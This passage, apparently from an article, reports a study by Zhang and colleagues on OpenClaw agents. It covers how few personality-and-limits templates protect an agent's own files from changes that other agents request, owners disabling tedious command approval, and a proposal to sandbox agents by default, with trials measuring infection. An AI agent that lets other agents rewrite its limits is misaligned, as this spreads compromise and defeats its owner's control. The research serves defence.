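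The researchers also checked 393 templates for the file that defines an agent's personality and limits. Of these, 45% mentioned security, usually to protect private data. The paper reports in one place that none of the templates protected the agent's own files from changes that other agents request, and in another that fewer than five (about 1% or less) had rules as strict as the strictest set in the trials.

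Inconvenience is one reason owners choose weak settings. Zhang and colleagues found 14 public reports of problems with OpenClaw's command approval system. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and switched to a weaker setting. Others reported that the system didn't work as described, including one whose security setting had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, so that owners would have to opt out. npm made a similar change when it blocked install scripts. Such a change protects people who never look at their settings, once they update. Owners might tolerate a sandbox better than command limits, because it doesn't ask for approval many times a day. But a sandbox that discards every file change would also discard useful notes. The trials measured only infection, not how well the agents did their ordinary work.
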